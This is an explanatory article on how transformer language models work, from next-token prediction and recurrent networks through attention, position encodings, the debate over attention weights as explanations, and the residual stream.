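# The transformer, the architecture of modern language models, and the dispute over whether such models understand

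## Language models before the transformer

A language model is a computer program that estimates the probability of each possible continuation of a text. The transformer is the design behind nearly all of today's large language models, including the ones that run ChatGPT. A group at Google published it in 2017 as a system for translating languages, and took its central operation, attention, from earlier translation systems. The transformer is easiest to understand as a response to the weaknesses of those earlier systems.

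### Predicting the next token

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, each of which is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. A vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens is enough to spell out any text, including rare words and typing errors, as Hanada notes in *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026).

The task is then to estimate one quantity, the probability of the next token given all the previous ones:

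$$P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \dots, \text{token}_{i-1})$$

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example "To be or not to __". A good model assigns most of the probability to "be" and spreads the rest over the remaining vocabulary. The probability of a whole passage is the product of such single steps: the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on. A model that assigned the right probabilities at every step would therefore assign the right probability to every possible text.

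Repeating this step generates text. The model outputs its list of probabilities, and a few lines of ordinary code pick a token, either the most probable one or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities. The code appends that token to the text, so that "To be or not to" becomes "To be or not to be", and feeds the longer text back into the model. The loop runs until the code picks a token that marks the end.

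The oldest way to get the probabilities is with an n-gram model, an idea that goes back to Claude Shannon. It counts how often each candidate word followed the last few words in a large collection of text. Hanada shows the weakness of this method with the phrase "London is the biggest city in". A model that counts three-word sequences uses only "city in", so "India" is as good a continuation as "England". Looking further back doesn't help much, because most long word sequences have never occurred before, and in practice counting stops working at four or five words. In December 2023 Hanada searched Google for the sentence "I was born in London and studied at Queen Mary", which is true of tens of thousands of people, and found no exact match.

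Vectors can represent similarity between different words or sentences, which counting cannot. A vector is a list of numbers. A language model starts by replacing each token with a vector of perhaps several hundred numbers, chosen so that tokens with similar uses get similar vectors. Word2Vec is a method that learns such vectors by predicting which words occur near each other. In a well-known example, subtracting its vector for "woman" from its vector for "queen" and adding its vector for "man" gives a vector close to the one for "king".

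A neural network does the rest. It consists of layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the output to the next layer. The weights determine what the network computes. Nobody sets them by hand. Training starts from arbitrary values and adjusts them to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the network is doing. For a language model, the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

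$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Here $w_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $T$ is the length of the text. If the model gave "be" a probability of 0.9, that position adds about 0.1 to the sum, while a probability of 0.01 would add about 4.6. For each weight, the training procedure uses the gradient to work out which direction of change would lower the loss, moves the weight slightly that way, and goes on to the next batch of text. Because the text contains the right answers, no one has to label anything, and any document can serve as training material.

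Researchers often report the loss as perplexity, $e^L$. A perplexity of $k$ means the model's predictions are roughly as uncertain as a choice among $k$ equally likely options. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (Khandelwal, He and colleagues, 2018) examined a pre-transformer model that had a perplexity of about 59 on newspaper text with a vocabulary of 10,000 words.

Today's chatbots are trained in two stages, and the phrase "trained to predict the next token" fully describes only the first. In that stage, pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text, often trillions of words of web pages, books and code. The result, a base model, continues text plausibly but, according to Millière and Buckner, doesn't reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Post-training then adjusts the same weights using example conversations, human rankings of competing answers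 and, for models meant to reason, tasks whose answers a program can check.

### Reading with a single state

How should a network take in "all the previous tokens" when their number keeps changing? The standard answer before 2017 was the recurrent neural network. Language "is a sequence that unfolds in time", as Jurafsky and Martin put it in *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), and a recurrent network goes through it in that order. It keeps one vector, the hidden state $h$, and updates it with each new token:

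$$h_t = \sigma(W_h h_{t-1} + W_e e_t + b)$$

The new state $h_t$ depends on the previous state $h_{t-1}$ and on the vector $e_t$ of the current token; $W_h$, $W_e$ and $b$ are weights, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. The weights are the same at every step, so the network can process a text of any length. The network predicts the next token from $h_t$ alone. That vector has to hold everything the network retains of the text so far, and it is the same size after five hundred tokens as after five.

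A recurrent network tends to lose information about distant words. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) showed that part of the reason lies in training. Suppose a token at step $k$ matters for a prediction at a much later step $t$. To learn this, the training procedure has to trace the error at $t$ back to $k$, and each step in between multiplies the signal by some factor. If none of these factors is larger than some number $\eta$ below 1, the signal shrinks at least as fast as $\eta^{t-k}$. With $\eta = 0.9$ and a gap of 50 steps, at most about half of one percent is left. With factors above 1 the signal can blow up instead, but scaling it down whenever it exceeds a threshold is a crude and effective remedy. The vanishing signal is harder to fix. Hanada puts the memory of a plain recurrent network at about ten steps.

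Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, had already proposed a network, the LSTM, in which the training signal can pass back through many steps without decaying. It does this with memory cells, whose contents are multiplied by exactly 1 from one step to the next. Gates with values between 0 and 1, which depend on the current input and state, control when the network writes to a cell and when it reads from it. Later versions add a gate for erasing. On artificial tasks, the LSTM learned to connect events more than 1,000 steps apart.

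On real text, LSTM language models made little use of distant context. Khandelwal and colleagues altered the preceding text given to trained models at test time. Cutting off everything beyond the most recent 150 to 250 tokens raised perplexity by only about 1%. Shuffling the words more than 50 tokens back had no effect, but replacing them with random words made predictions worse. The models had apparently kept a rough idea of what the earlier text was about but lost its word order. The pattern held when the size of the model or its training settings changed. The models' lack of training on scrambled text can't account for the result on distant word order, because it would make shuffling look more harmful than it is.

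The other difficulty with recurrence is that its steps cannot run in parallel. Computing $h_t$ requires $h_{t-1}$, which requires $h_{t-2}$, and so on back to the start. A passage of 1,000 tokens therefore takes 1,000 sequential steps, however many processors are available. This is especially frustrating in training, where the entire passage is known in advance.

### Attention, with and without recurrence

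The single state caused the most visible problems in machine translation. Neural translation systems of 2014 used one recurrent network, the encoder, to turn the source sentence into a fixed-length vector, and another, the decoder, to write the translation from that vector. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) used 8,000 numbers to represent each source sentence, whatever its length.

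Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation*, found that the quality of such translations fell steeply as sentences grew longer. In one example, a 44-word English sentence about rules that keep marijuana businesses away from schools became French that means, roughly, that preventive questions arise about the balance of children's rights within the limits of a blood-collection company. The most obvious hypothesis, they wrote, was that the vector had too little room, so the network had to "sacrifice" some topics to retain others.

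That was probably only part of the reason. Cho and colleagues had trained on sentences of at most 30 words, so their training data also lacked long ones. In *Overcoming the Curse of Sentence Length for Neural Machine Translation* (2014), Jean Pouget-Abadie and colleagues pointed to the scarcity of long sentences in the available training text, and got better results by cutting long sentences into short clauses and translating them one at a time. Sutskever and colleagues, with a much larger state, had little trouble with long sentences once they fed in the source words in reverse order. Reversal alone raised their BLEU score from 25.9 to 30.6. BLEU measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how closely a machine translation matches the wording of a human one. Reversal adds no room to the vector, but it puts the opening words of the source next to the opening words of the translation. Sutskever and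 colleagues believed this made the links between the two easier to learn, though they did not claim to have a complete explanation.

*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) removed the bottleneck by using an encoder that keeps a vector for every source word instead of one for the whole sentence. Each vector carries information about the surrounding words as well, because the encoder reads the sentence both forwards and backwards. Before the decoder writes a word, a small network scores how relevant every source word is at that moment. The system converts the scores into weights that sum to one and uses them to take a weighted average of the source vectors. The decoder uses this average, its own state and the word it has just written to choose the next word.

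These shares are called attention weights. The system computes new ones for each word it writes, unlike the weights of the network, which stay fixed after training. The scoring network learns with the rest of the system from the loss on the translations, without labels showing which French word corresponds to which English one.

The attention weights can be plotted, and many look sensible. When the system translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", it put its weight on "Area" to produce "zone", then moved backwards through the other two words. When it translated "the man", it put weight on both English words to produce "l'", which makes sense because the French article depends on the noun that follows.

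With the same data and a limit of 50 words per training sentence, the BLEU score rose from 17.82 without attention to 26.75 with it. A version with attention trained only on sentences of up to 30 words still beat the older design trained on sentences of up to 50. On test sentences of 50 words or more, the older design's performance fell sharply, while the version with attention trained on the longer sentences showed no decline. In one example, the older system began well but then turned "based on his status as a health care worker at a hospital" into "based on his state of health". The new system translated the phrase correctly. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of attention, since the new encoder also read in both directions, unlike the old one. A system could also score well without attention in 2014. The best single network of Sutskever and colleagues reached 30.59 without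 it, against 28.45 for the longest-trained system of Bahdanau and colleagues, though the Sutskever network was larger and had a bigger vocabulary.

The name "attention" comes from research on vision. Soydaner (2022), in *Attention Mechanism in Neural Networks*, dates the first attempts to build visual attention into neural networks to the late 1980s. The first working system inspired by the fovea, the small part of the retina that provides sharp vision, followed in 2010. In the translation system, the word refers only to a weighted average.

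Attention spread quickly, but almost always as an addition to a recurrent network, which still had to process the text step by step. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) dropped the recurrent network, as one of them, Jakob Uszkoreit, had proposed. Their transformer uses attention both to connect a translation to its source and to let each position in a text draw directly on the others. Researchers had already tried the second use, called self-attention, inside LSTMs. A word 200 tokens back is then one step away instead of 200, and during training the network can process all positions at once. On the English-to-French test set that the 2014 systems had used, the transformer scored 41.8. Attention also has a drawback, which Bahdanau and colleagues had already noticed in their own system. It compares every word with every other, which takes little computation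 for a sentence of 30 words but far more for a book.

Researchers disagree sharply about the models that grew out of this design. Some credit them with understanding language, or something close to it, while others see fluent pattern matching with little behind it. Both sides appeal to how the models are built. One argument holds that a system trained to predict the next token can learn only which tokens tend to follow which. Another draws the opposite conclusion from the same training. Hanada observes that predicting what comes after "Messi is greater than" requires knowing about football, Messi's rivals, and what the passage was discussing. Millière and Buckner divide the evidence into facts about a model before training, such as its architecture, objective and data, and facts about the trained model, such as its behaviour and internal workings. They think the first kind can settle some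 of these questions, given certain philosophical commitments, but that researchers often have to examine the trained model itself.

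## How attention lets each token draw on the others

The 2014 translation system used a small neural network to score how relevant each source word was. The transformer computes its scores with a dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It also uses attention within a single text. In the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy", for example, the model first looks up the same vector for "it" as in any other sentence. Attention can then add information about the class to that vector.

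### Queries, keys and values

Let $x_i$ be the vector at position $i$. The model multiplies it by three matrices of weights, which gives three new vectors. In the notation of Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, these are

$$q_i = W^{(Q)}x_i, \qquad k_i = W^{(K)}x_i, \qquad v_i = W^{(V)}x_i$$

The vector $q_i$ is the query, $k_i$ the key and $v_i$ the value. The names suggest a search, in which the model compares the query of one position with the keys of all the others. The better a key matches, the more of the corresponding value the model takes. Because keys and values come from different matrices, the features that make a token a good match can differ from the information it passes on.

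The match score between position $i$ and position $j$ is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of $d_k$, the number of entries in each:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights. It raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the results are positive and sum to one:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}}$$

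The output for position $i$ is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight: $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$.

Vaswani and colleagues wrote the operation for all positions at once:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

$Q$ is a matrix with one query per row, and $K$ and $V$ hold the keys and values in the same way. The $T$ means that the rows of $K$ become columns. For a text of $n$ tokens, $QK^T$ is an $n \times n$ table whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the dot product of query $i$ with key $j$. Softmax works on each row separately, and multiplying the result by $V$ gives the weighted sums. Because the table has $n^2$ entries, the computation attention requires grows with the square of the text's length. Vaswani and colleagues preferred dot products to a small scoring network because highly optimized code for matrix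 multiplication makes them much faster in practice.

Attention scores are divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because large scores would slow down learning. Suppose the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The product of two such entries also has mean 0 and variance 1, and the sum of $d_k$ products has variance $d_k$. A typical dot product therefore has a size of about $\sqrt{d_k}$, which is 8 for the 64-entry queries and keys of the 2017 model. Softmax turns differences between scores into ratios between weights, and a difference of 8 becomes a ratio of about 3,000 to 1, so nearly all the weight would land on one token. When a score changes slightly, its attention weight $\alpha$ changes at the rate $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, which is close to zero if $\alpha$ is close to 0 or 1. The training procedure would then have almost no signal for improving the scores.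 Dividing the dot products by $\sqrt{d_k}$ brings their variance back to 1.

Vaswani and colleagues only suspected that this was the reason. They were trying to explain an earlier finding that unscaled dot products did worse than a scoring network when $d_k$ was large. The assumption of independent entries also fits a network at the start of training better than a trained one.

### A worked example

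This example uses invented numbers and leaves out most of the sentence. Suppose $d_k = 2$ and the query for "it" is $(2, 0)$.

| Token | Key | Dot product with the query | Divided by $\sqrt{2}$ | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| student | (0.5, 1) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.10 | (1, 0) |
| class | (2, 0) | 4 | 2.83 | 0.85 | (0, 1) |
| it | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | (0, 0) |

The output is $0.10 \times (1,0) + 0.85 \times (0,1) + 0.05 \times (0,0) = (0.10, 0.85)$, which is mostly the value of "class". Without the division by $\sqrt{2}$, the weight on "class" would have been 0.94 instead of 0.85. The model then multiplies the output by another matrix and adds the result to its existing vector for "it".

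The matrices $W^{(Q)}$, $W^{(K)}$ and $W^{(V)}$ stay fixed after training, but the attention weights 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05 are specific to this sentence. Replacing "class" with "hotel" would change that token's key, and therefore all three attention weights. A layer that combined positions using fixed weights would give the fifth token of a text the same importance whatever that token was.

### The causal mask

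In the example, "it" drew only on itself and on earlier words. Language models enforce this with a causal mask. During training, the model processes all positions of a passage at once and predicts the next token at each one. That token is already in the input, so without a mask the model could copy it. The mask sets the score $s_{ij}$ to $-\infty$ wherever $j$ comes after $i$. Since $e^{-\infty}$ is zero, later tokens get an attention weight of zero.

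Some transformers don't need a mask. In the 2017 translation system, an encoder processed the source sentence without a mask, and a decoder generated the translation with one. The decoder also drew on the source sentence, using queries from the translation and keys and values from the encoder. BERT, a 2018 model that Google built for analysing text, has only an encoder. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that the field has since moved towards decoders such as GPT, Claude and Gemini because they can generate text.

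The mask prevents a pronoun's vector from drawing on the words after it. In "The student left the class for the seminar because it was dull", "it" means the class. If the last word is "livelier" instead, "it" means the seminar. The sentences are identical up to the last word, so a masked model computes the same vector for "it" in both. The model can combine "dull" or "livelier" with the earlier words only at the last word.

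### Several heads

One set of attention weights gives each position a single mixture. But a position may need several things at once, such as the noun that a pronoun refers to and the verb of the clause, and averaging them would blur both. The transformer therefore runs several attention operations, called heads, side by side, each with its own three matrices. The 2017 base model has 8 heads in each attention layer. Its vectors have 512 entries, but each head works with queries, keys and values of 64 entries, so the 8 heads together take about as much computation as one full-sized head. The model joins the 8 outputs end to end and multiplies the result by another matrix.

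Vaswani and colleagues varied the number of heads while keeping the amount of computation constant, and found that using more than one head modestly improved English-to-German translation. A single head scored 24.9 BLEU, 8 and 16 heads scored 25.8, and 32 heads scored 25.4. With 32 heads, each query and key had only 16 entries. Shrinking the queries and keys to 16 entries with 8 heads also lowered the score, to 25.1, which suggests that very short vectors make it hard to judge how well two tokens match.

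According to Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* (2026), a leaner variant called grouped-query attention has largely replaced this design in current models. Each head still has its own queries, but several heads share keys and values. One small Llama model from Meta, for instance, has 32 query heads per layer but only 8 sets of keys and values.

### Supplying word order

The attention formula contains nothing about where a token stands. A score depends on the two vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$, but not on the numbers $i$ and $j$. Li (2026), in *Position Encoding in Transformers*, expresses this as

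$$\text{Attn}(PX) = P\,\text{Attn}(X)$$

where $X$ is the matrix of input vectors and $P$ is any reordering of its rows. Shuffling the input only shuffles the output. Without a mask, "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" would therefore give "dog" exactly the same vector.

Vaswani and colleagues added a second vector to each token's vector, one that depends only on the token's position:

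$$PE_{(pos,\,2i)} = \sin\left(\frac{pos}{10000^{2i/d_{\text{model}}}}\right), \qquad PE_{(pos,\,2i+1)} = \cos\left(\frac{pos}{10000^{2i/d_{\text{model}}}}\right)$$

Here $pos$ is the position, $2i$ and $2i+1$ number the entries of the vector, and $d_{\text{model}}$ is its length, 512 in the base model. Li compares each pair of sine and cosine to the hand of a clock. The fastest hand turns by one radian (about 57 degrees) per token and separates neighbouring positions. The slowest takes about 60,000 tokens to go round once. Together the hands identify a position. Moving forward three tokens turns each hand by its own fixed angle, whatever the starting position. Vaswani and colleagues hoped that this would make it easy for the model to learn to attend to "the token three places back". They also tried learning the position vectors in training, and translation quality was nearly identical. They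 kept the sine waves because these might work on texts longer than any seen in training. Li warns that being able to compute an encoding for a distant position doesn't mean that the rest of the model can handle a text of that length.

Many later models use rotary position embedding instead, which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) proposed in *RoFormer*. *LeRoPE* (2026), a paper on refining the method, calls it the standard choice for modern language models. It adds nothing to the token vectors. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. If the query is at position $m$, the key at position $n$, and the pair turns by $\theta$ per token, the pair's contribution to the dot product becomes

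$$q_m^{T}\,R\big((n-m)\theta\big)\,k_n$$

where $R$ is a rotation by the angle in brackets. The positions $m$ and $n$ now matter only through their difference. This is because a dot product depends on the lengths of the two arrows and the angle between them, and rotating both changes that angle by $(n-m)\theta$.

In the example above, the query of "it" and the key of "class" are both $(2,0)$, so they point the same way and their dot product is 4. "Class" stands two tokens before "it". If this pair of coordinates turns by one radian per token, as the fastest pair does, the query and key end up two radians apart and the dot product falls to $4\cos 2 \approx -1.7$. The slowest pair turns by roughly a ten-thousandth of a radian per token, which would leave the dot product at almost exactly 4. The faster a pair turns, the more sensitive its dot product is to the distance between tokens.

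A trained model can use the fast and slow pairs differently. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) examined Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. Most of its heads relied mainly on the slow pairs, probably to match tokens by meaning. A few heads, especially in the first and last layers, relied on the fast pairs and attended purely by position, for example always to the previous token. Barbero and colleagues also disputed a common justification for the method, given by Su and colleagues, that it weakens the link between tokens as they get further apart. The link does weaken with distance if all queries and keys are the same constant vector, but if they are random, the average score is zero at every distance. Also, for any query and any chosen distance, there is a key that makes the attention weight largest at that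 distance.

A language model with a causal mask doesn't have to be given word order. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022), Haviv, Ram and colleagues trained such models with no position encoding. At 1.3 billion weights, one reached a perplexity of 13.10, against 13.05 for a model with learned position vectors and 12.51 for one that lowers attention scores in proportion to distance. The models without an encoding still depended on word order, since shuffling the preceding tokens raised their average loss from about 4 to about 11. By contrast, a model with no causal mask, trained to fill in missing words, had a perplexity of 147 without a position encoding and about 4 with one.

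The mask makes position recoverable because it gives each position a different number of available tokens. Suppose that a head spreads its weight evenly, and that the marker at the start of the text has a value of 1 while every other token has a value of 0. The head's output at position $t$ is then $1/t$, from which later parts of the network can compute $t$. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) proved that a single masked layer is enough to recover positions. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Haviv and colleagues did find position information in their trained models, using a probe, a small classifier trained to read information from a model's internal vectors. The probe could estimate each token's position after about four layers.

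Some of the newest models rely partly on this kind of implicit information. They alternate local layers with global ones, which cover the whole text and have no position encoding. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (Dawes, Alonso and colleagues, 2026) gives Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as an example. A November 2026 base model listed in Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* has a similar design. Every fourth layer covers the whole text without position encoding, and the rest use rotary encoding within a window of 2,048 tokens.

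Dawes and colleagues explain how the global layers can still detect how far apart tokens are. If a local layer averages over the last 64 tokens, two neighbouring positions share 63 of those tokens and end up with similar vectors, while positions 64 or more apart share none. A global layer can therefore use similarity as a sign of closeness. In models of up to about 350 million weights, they found this pattern before training began, and training made it stronger.

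The choice of encoding also affects what a model learns. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) compared how models retrieve an item mentioned earlier in a text. Models with the same rotary encoding in every layer mostly located it by its position, while models that varied the encoding across layers mostly located it by its meaning. In a controlled series of training runs, adding local layers and removing rotary encoding from the global layers produced this change, but adding local layers alone did not.

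### Human attention and explanations

A transformer's attention has no single focus, unlike that of a person who follows one conversation at a party and misses most of the others. The model computes a value vector for every token, and each head computes separate attention weights for each position. The encoder of the 2017 base model has 6 layers of 8 heads, so a sentence of 30 tokens produces 1,440 sets of attention weights, none of which alone is "what the model is attending to". Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mention earlier work that found a correlation between human attention and attention weights, which was fairly strong where people agreed with one another. That correlation doesn't show that the underlying processes are alike.

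Attention weights may not explain a model's output, partly because a token can have a large weight and still contribute nothing to the sum. In the worked example, "it" has the value $(0,0)$, so it would add nothing even with an attention weight of 0.9. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention might make models easier to interpret. They showed two heads whose weights for the word "its" were sharply concentrated and apparently helped to work out what the word referred to. Researchers often present such weights as a heatmap, with the most heavily weighted words in the darkest colour, which can lead readers to conclude that those words caused the output.

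Jain and Wallace tested the idea on LSTMs that processed a text in both directions. A single attention layer averaged the LSTM's states, and the network used that average to make its decision. The tasks included judging whether film reviews were positive, detecting diabetes in hospital records and answering questions. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explained the decisions, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the output.

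Attention weights agreed only weakly with other measures of a word's importance. Jain and Wallace measured importance by deleting each word in turn, and by using gradients to calculate how strongly the output responded to it. They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for none. The average between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 depending on the task. The deletion and gradient rankings generally agreed with each other much better. When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a simple network that processed each word separately, the agreement between attention and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. They suspected this was because an LSTM's state at each word also contains information about the words around it. A large attention weight at the word "waste" may then reflect much more than that word.

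To test whether different attention weights would change the output, Jain and Wallace replaced those weights and kept the rest of the trained network fixed. For one negative film review, the original weights emphasized "waste", but they found others that emphasized "was" and led to the same confident verdict. Randomly shuffling the weights moved that output by a median of only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing the weights did change the output for hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few words were probably decisive.

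Replying in *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the correlation results convincing but objected to the replacement of attention weights. A network computes these weights using parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had bypassed those parameters and chosen new weights separately for each text, so they hadn't shown that any trained model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide *an* explanation without providing the only one. An average film review in the data has 179 tokens, which the network reduces to a single number, so it is unsurprising that many different mixtures give the same result.

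They then ran their own tests, scoring the models by F1, which is 1 for perfect classification. Forcing attention to be uniform barely hurt performance on the two news datasets. On one, F1 fell from 0.964 to 0.960. Because these tasks hardly needed attention, they were of little use for testing whether it explains anything. Retraining the same model from different random starting points also changed the attention weights noticeably in some cases, which makes some of the differences Jain and Wallace found look less extreme.

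Next, Wiegreffe and Pinter took the attention weights from a trained LSTM and used them in a simpler network that processed each word without its context. On the diabetes task, this network scored 0.404 with uniform weights, 0.699 when it learned its own weights, and 0.753 with the LSTM's weights. The LSTM's weights evidently contained information about which words mattered.

Finally, they trained complete models to match the original outputs while using attention weights as different as possible from the originals. This worked, although the weights usually couldn't move as far as Jain and Wallace's without affecting the predictions. With the altered weights, the simple network scored only 0.503 on the diabetes task and did worse on film reviews than with uniform weights. The altered weights worked as well as the originals on one task, telling acute from chronic anemia.

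The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a human reader, from a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its output. They defend attention weights as potentially plausible explanations and show that the weights are not arbitrary. But they confirm that models with quite different attention can make the same predictions, and say this should worry anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation". Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients and word deletion are also imperfect measures of importance.

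Later studies found that attention weights can be plausible without being faithful. In *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019), people judged one model's attention weights sensible 93.3% of the time, but ranking words by attention was no better than chance at finding the most influential one. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) pointed out that earlier tests had ignored whether a word counted for or against the output. Attention weights can't show this by themselves because they are never negative. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) looked only at tasks where attention did correlate with importance, and asked whether showing people the attention increased their trust in the model and their reliance on it. They concluded that attention did not work as an explanation even in these tasks.

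Most of the early evidence came from classifiers, and *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the question as contested. The problem that Jain and Wallace suspected in LSTMs also arises in transformers. After the first layer, the vector at each position already contains information from other positions, so attending to a position is no longer the same as attending to its word. *ICE* (2026) tested attention-based explanations in seven language models, using a faithfulness score where anything below 50% counts as misleading. On the same set of film reviews, the score was 44% for GPT-2 and 95% for a Qwen model. In the three models where *ICE* also compared the explanations with human judgements, the score had almost no correlation with how well the two matched. *ICE* therefore advises testing attention weights on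 the particular model and task before using them as an explanation.

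## The layers, weights and output of a transformer

Attention moves information between tokens. The other parts of the network turn each token into a vector, process that vector between rounds of attention, and convert the result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

### One token's path through the network

GPT-3, the OpenAI model introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), has a table with one row for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary. Each row is a vector of 12,288 numbers. To process the last word of "To be or not to", the model looks up the row for "to" and adds a vector for the word's position. The resulting vector does not yet depend on the other words in the sentence.

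The vector then passes through 96 layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. If $x$ is the vector for "to" when it reaches a layer, the layer computes

$$x' = x + \text{Attention}(\text{Norm}(x)), \qquad x'' = x' + \text{FFN}(\text{Norm}(x'))$$

and passes $x''$ on to the next. Attention also uses the vectors of the earlier words. The feed-forward part, FFN, uses only the vector for "to".

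Norm stands for layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then scales and shifts each entry by amounts learned in training. This keeps the inputs to each part in a steady range even if the running vector grows from layer to layer. The 2017 transformer normalized after each addition, computing $\text{Norm}(x + \text{Attention}(x))$. GPT-3 instead normalizes the input to each part, which tends to make training more stable and leaves the running vector unnormalized.

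Vaswani and colleagues defined the feed-forward part as

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\; xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

In the base model of "Attention Is All You Need", the matrix $W_1$ turns a vector of 512 entries into 2,048 numbers, one for each inner unit. Each number measures how well the vector matches a pattern stored in one column of $W_1$. The function $\max(0, \cdot)$ replaces negative numbers with zero. Each remaining number then multiplies one row of $W_2$, and the sum of these rows is the output, again with 512 entries. Each inner unit therefore works like a rule that, if the vector matches its pattern, adds its row of $W_2$ to the output in proportion to the match. Without $\max(0, \cdot)$, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix, $W_1W_2$, and the extra units would add nothing.

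The feed-forward weights are the same at every position but differ from layer to layer. Each GPT-3 layer has 49,152 inner units, four times the number of entries in a vector. The 2017 model used the same ratio.

After the last layer, the model normalizes the vector for "to" once more and multiplies it by a matrix that has one column per vocabulary token. This gives about 50,000 scores, called logits, and softmax turns them into probabilities. Vaswani and colleagues used the same token vectors for input and output, so the logit for "be" is the dot product of the final vector with the vector the model looks up when "be" is an input.

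The model makes such a prediction at every position, but a program that generates text uses only the last one. That prediction still depends on the earlier positions, because "to" draws on their keys and values in every layer.

### From probabilities to text

When the code outside the network draws the next token at random, a setting called temperature, $T$, controls how adventurous the choice is. The code divides every logit $z_i$ by $T$ before applying softmax:

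$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here are the results for invented logits and a vocabulary of only three tokens:

| Token | Logit | Probability at $T=0.5$ | Probability at $T=1$ | Probability at $T=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| be | 4 | 0.980 | 0.844 | 0.629 |
| do | 2 | 0.018 | 0.114 | 0.231 |
| go | 1 | 0.002 | 0.042 | 0.140 |

The lower the temperature, the more often the system picks the most probable token. Many systems also discard the least likely tokens before drawing one, since tens of thousands of very improbable tokens can together have a noticeable probability. The randomness comes entirely from the draw. Apart from rounding differences, the network gives the same probabilities each time it processes the same text.

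Suppose the code picks "be". The model then has to process that token, but it doesn't have to reprocess the earlier ones, because the causal mask keeps their keys and values the same. The software stores these keys and values in memory as the KV cache. For each token, GPT-3's cache holds two vectors of 12,288 numbers in each of 96 layers, or about 2.4 million numbers.

Some recent systems produce several tokens per step. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a small extra network that drafts five tokens at once. The main model then checks the draft, which is faster than generating the tokens one at a time.

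### The residual stream

Because every layer adds its result to the running vector, the final vector is a sum. If $e$ is the initial vector for "to", and $a_l$ and $f_l$ are the outputs of attention and the feed-forward part in layer $l$, then

$$x_{\text{final}} = e + \sum_{l=1}^{96} (a_l + f_l)$$

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own. Each layer reads from it by multiplying it by a matrix, and writes to it by adding a vector. Layer 40 can therefore use something that layer 3 added, even if the layers between did nothing with it.

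Each head in an attention layer also contributes separately to the layer's output. Elhage and colleagues point out that the matrix applied to the heads' joined outputs can be split into one block per head. Multiplying each head's output by its own block and adding the results gives exactly the same answer as applying the whole matrix.

Many pieces of information can share the stream because a vector with thousands of entries has room for many directions. A GPT-3 head works with only 128 numbers, so two heads can write to different directions without interfering. The stream's capacity is still limited. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier feed-forward layers contain about 100 times as many units as the stream has entries. They also found feed-forward units whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights. These units may free up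 space by subtracting the pattern they detect.

A transformer with no layers would convert a token's vector straight into logits, so it could learn only which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". A full transformer also contains this direct path, as the term $e$ in the sum. After "To be or not to", $e$ can favour words that often follow "to", but the layers must supply anything that depends on the earlier words.

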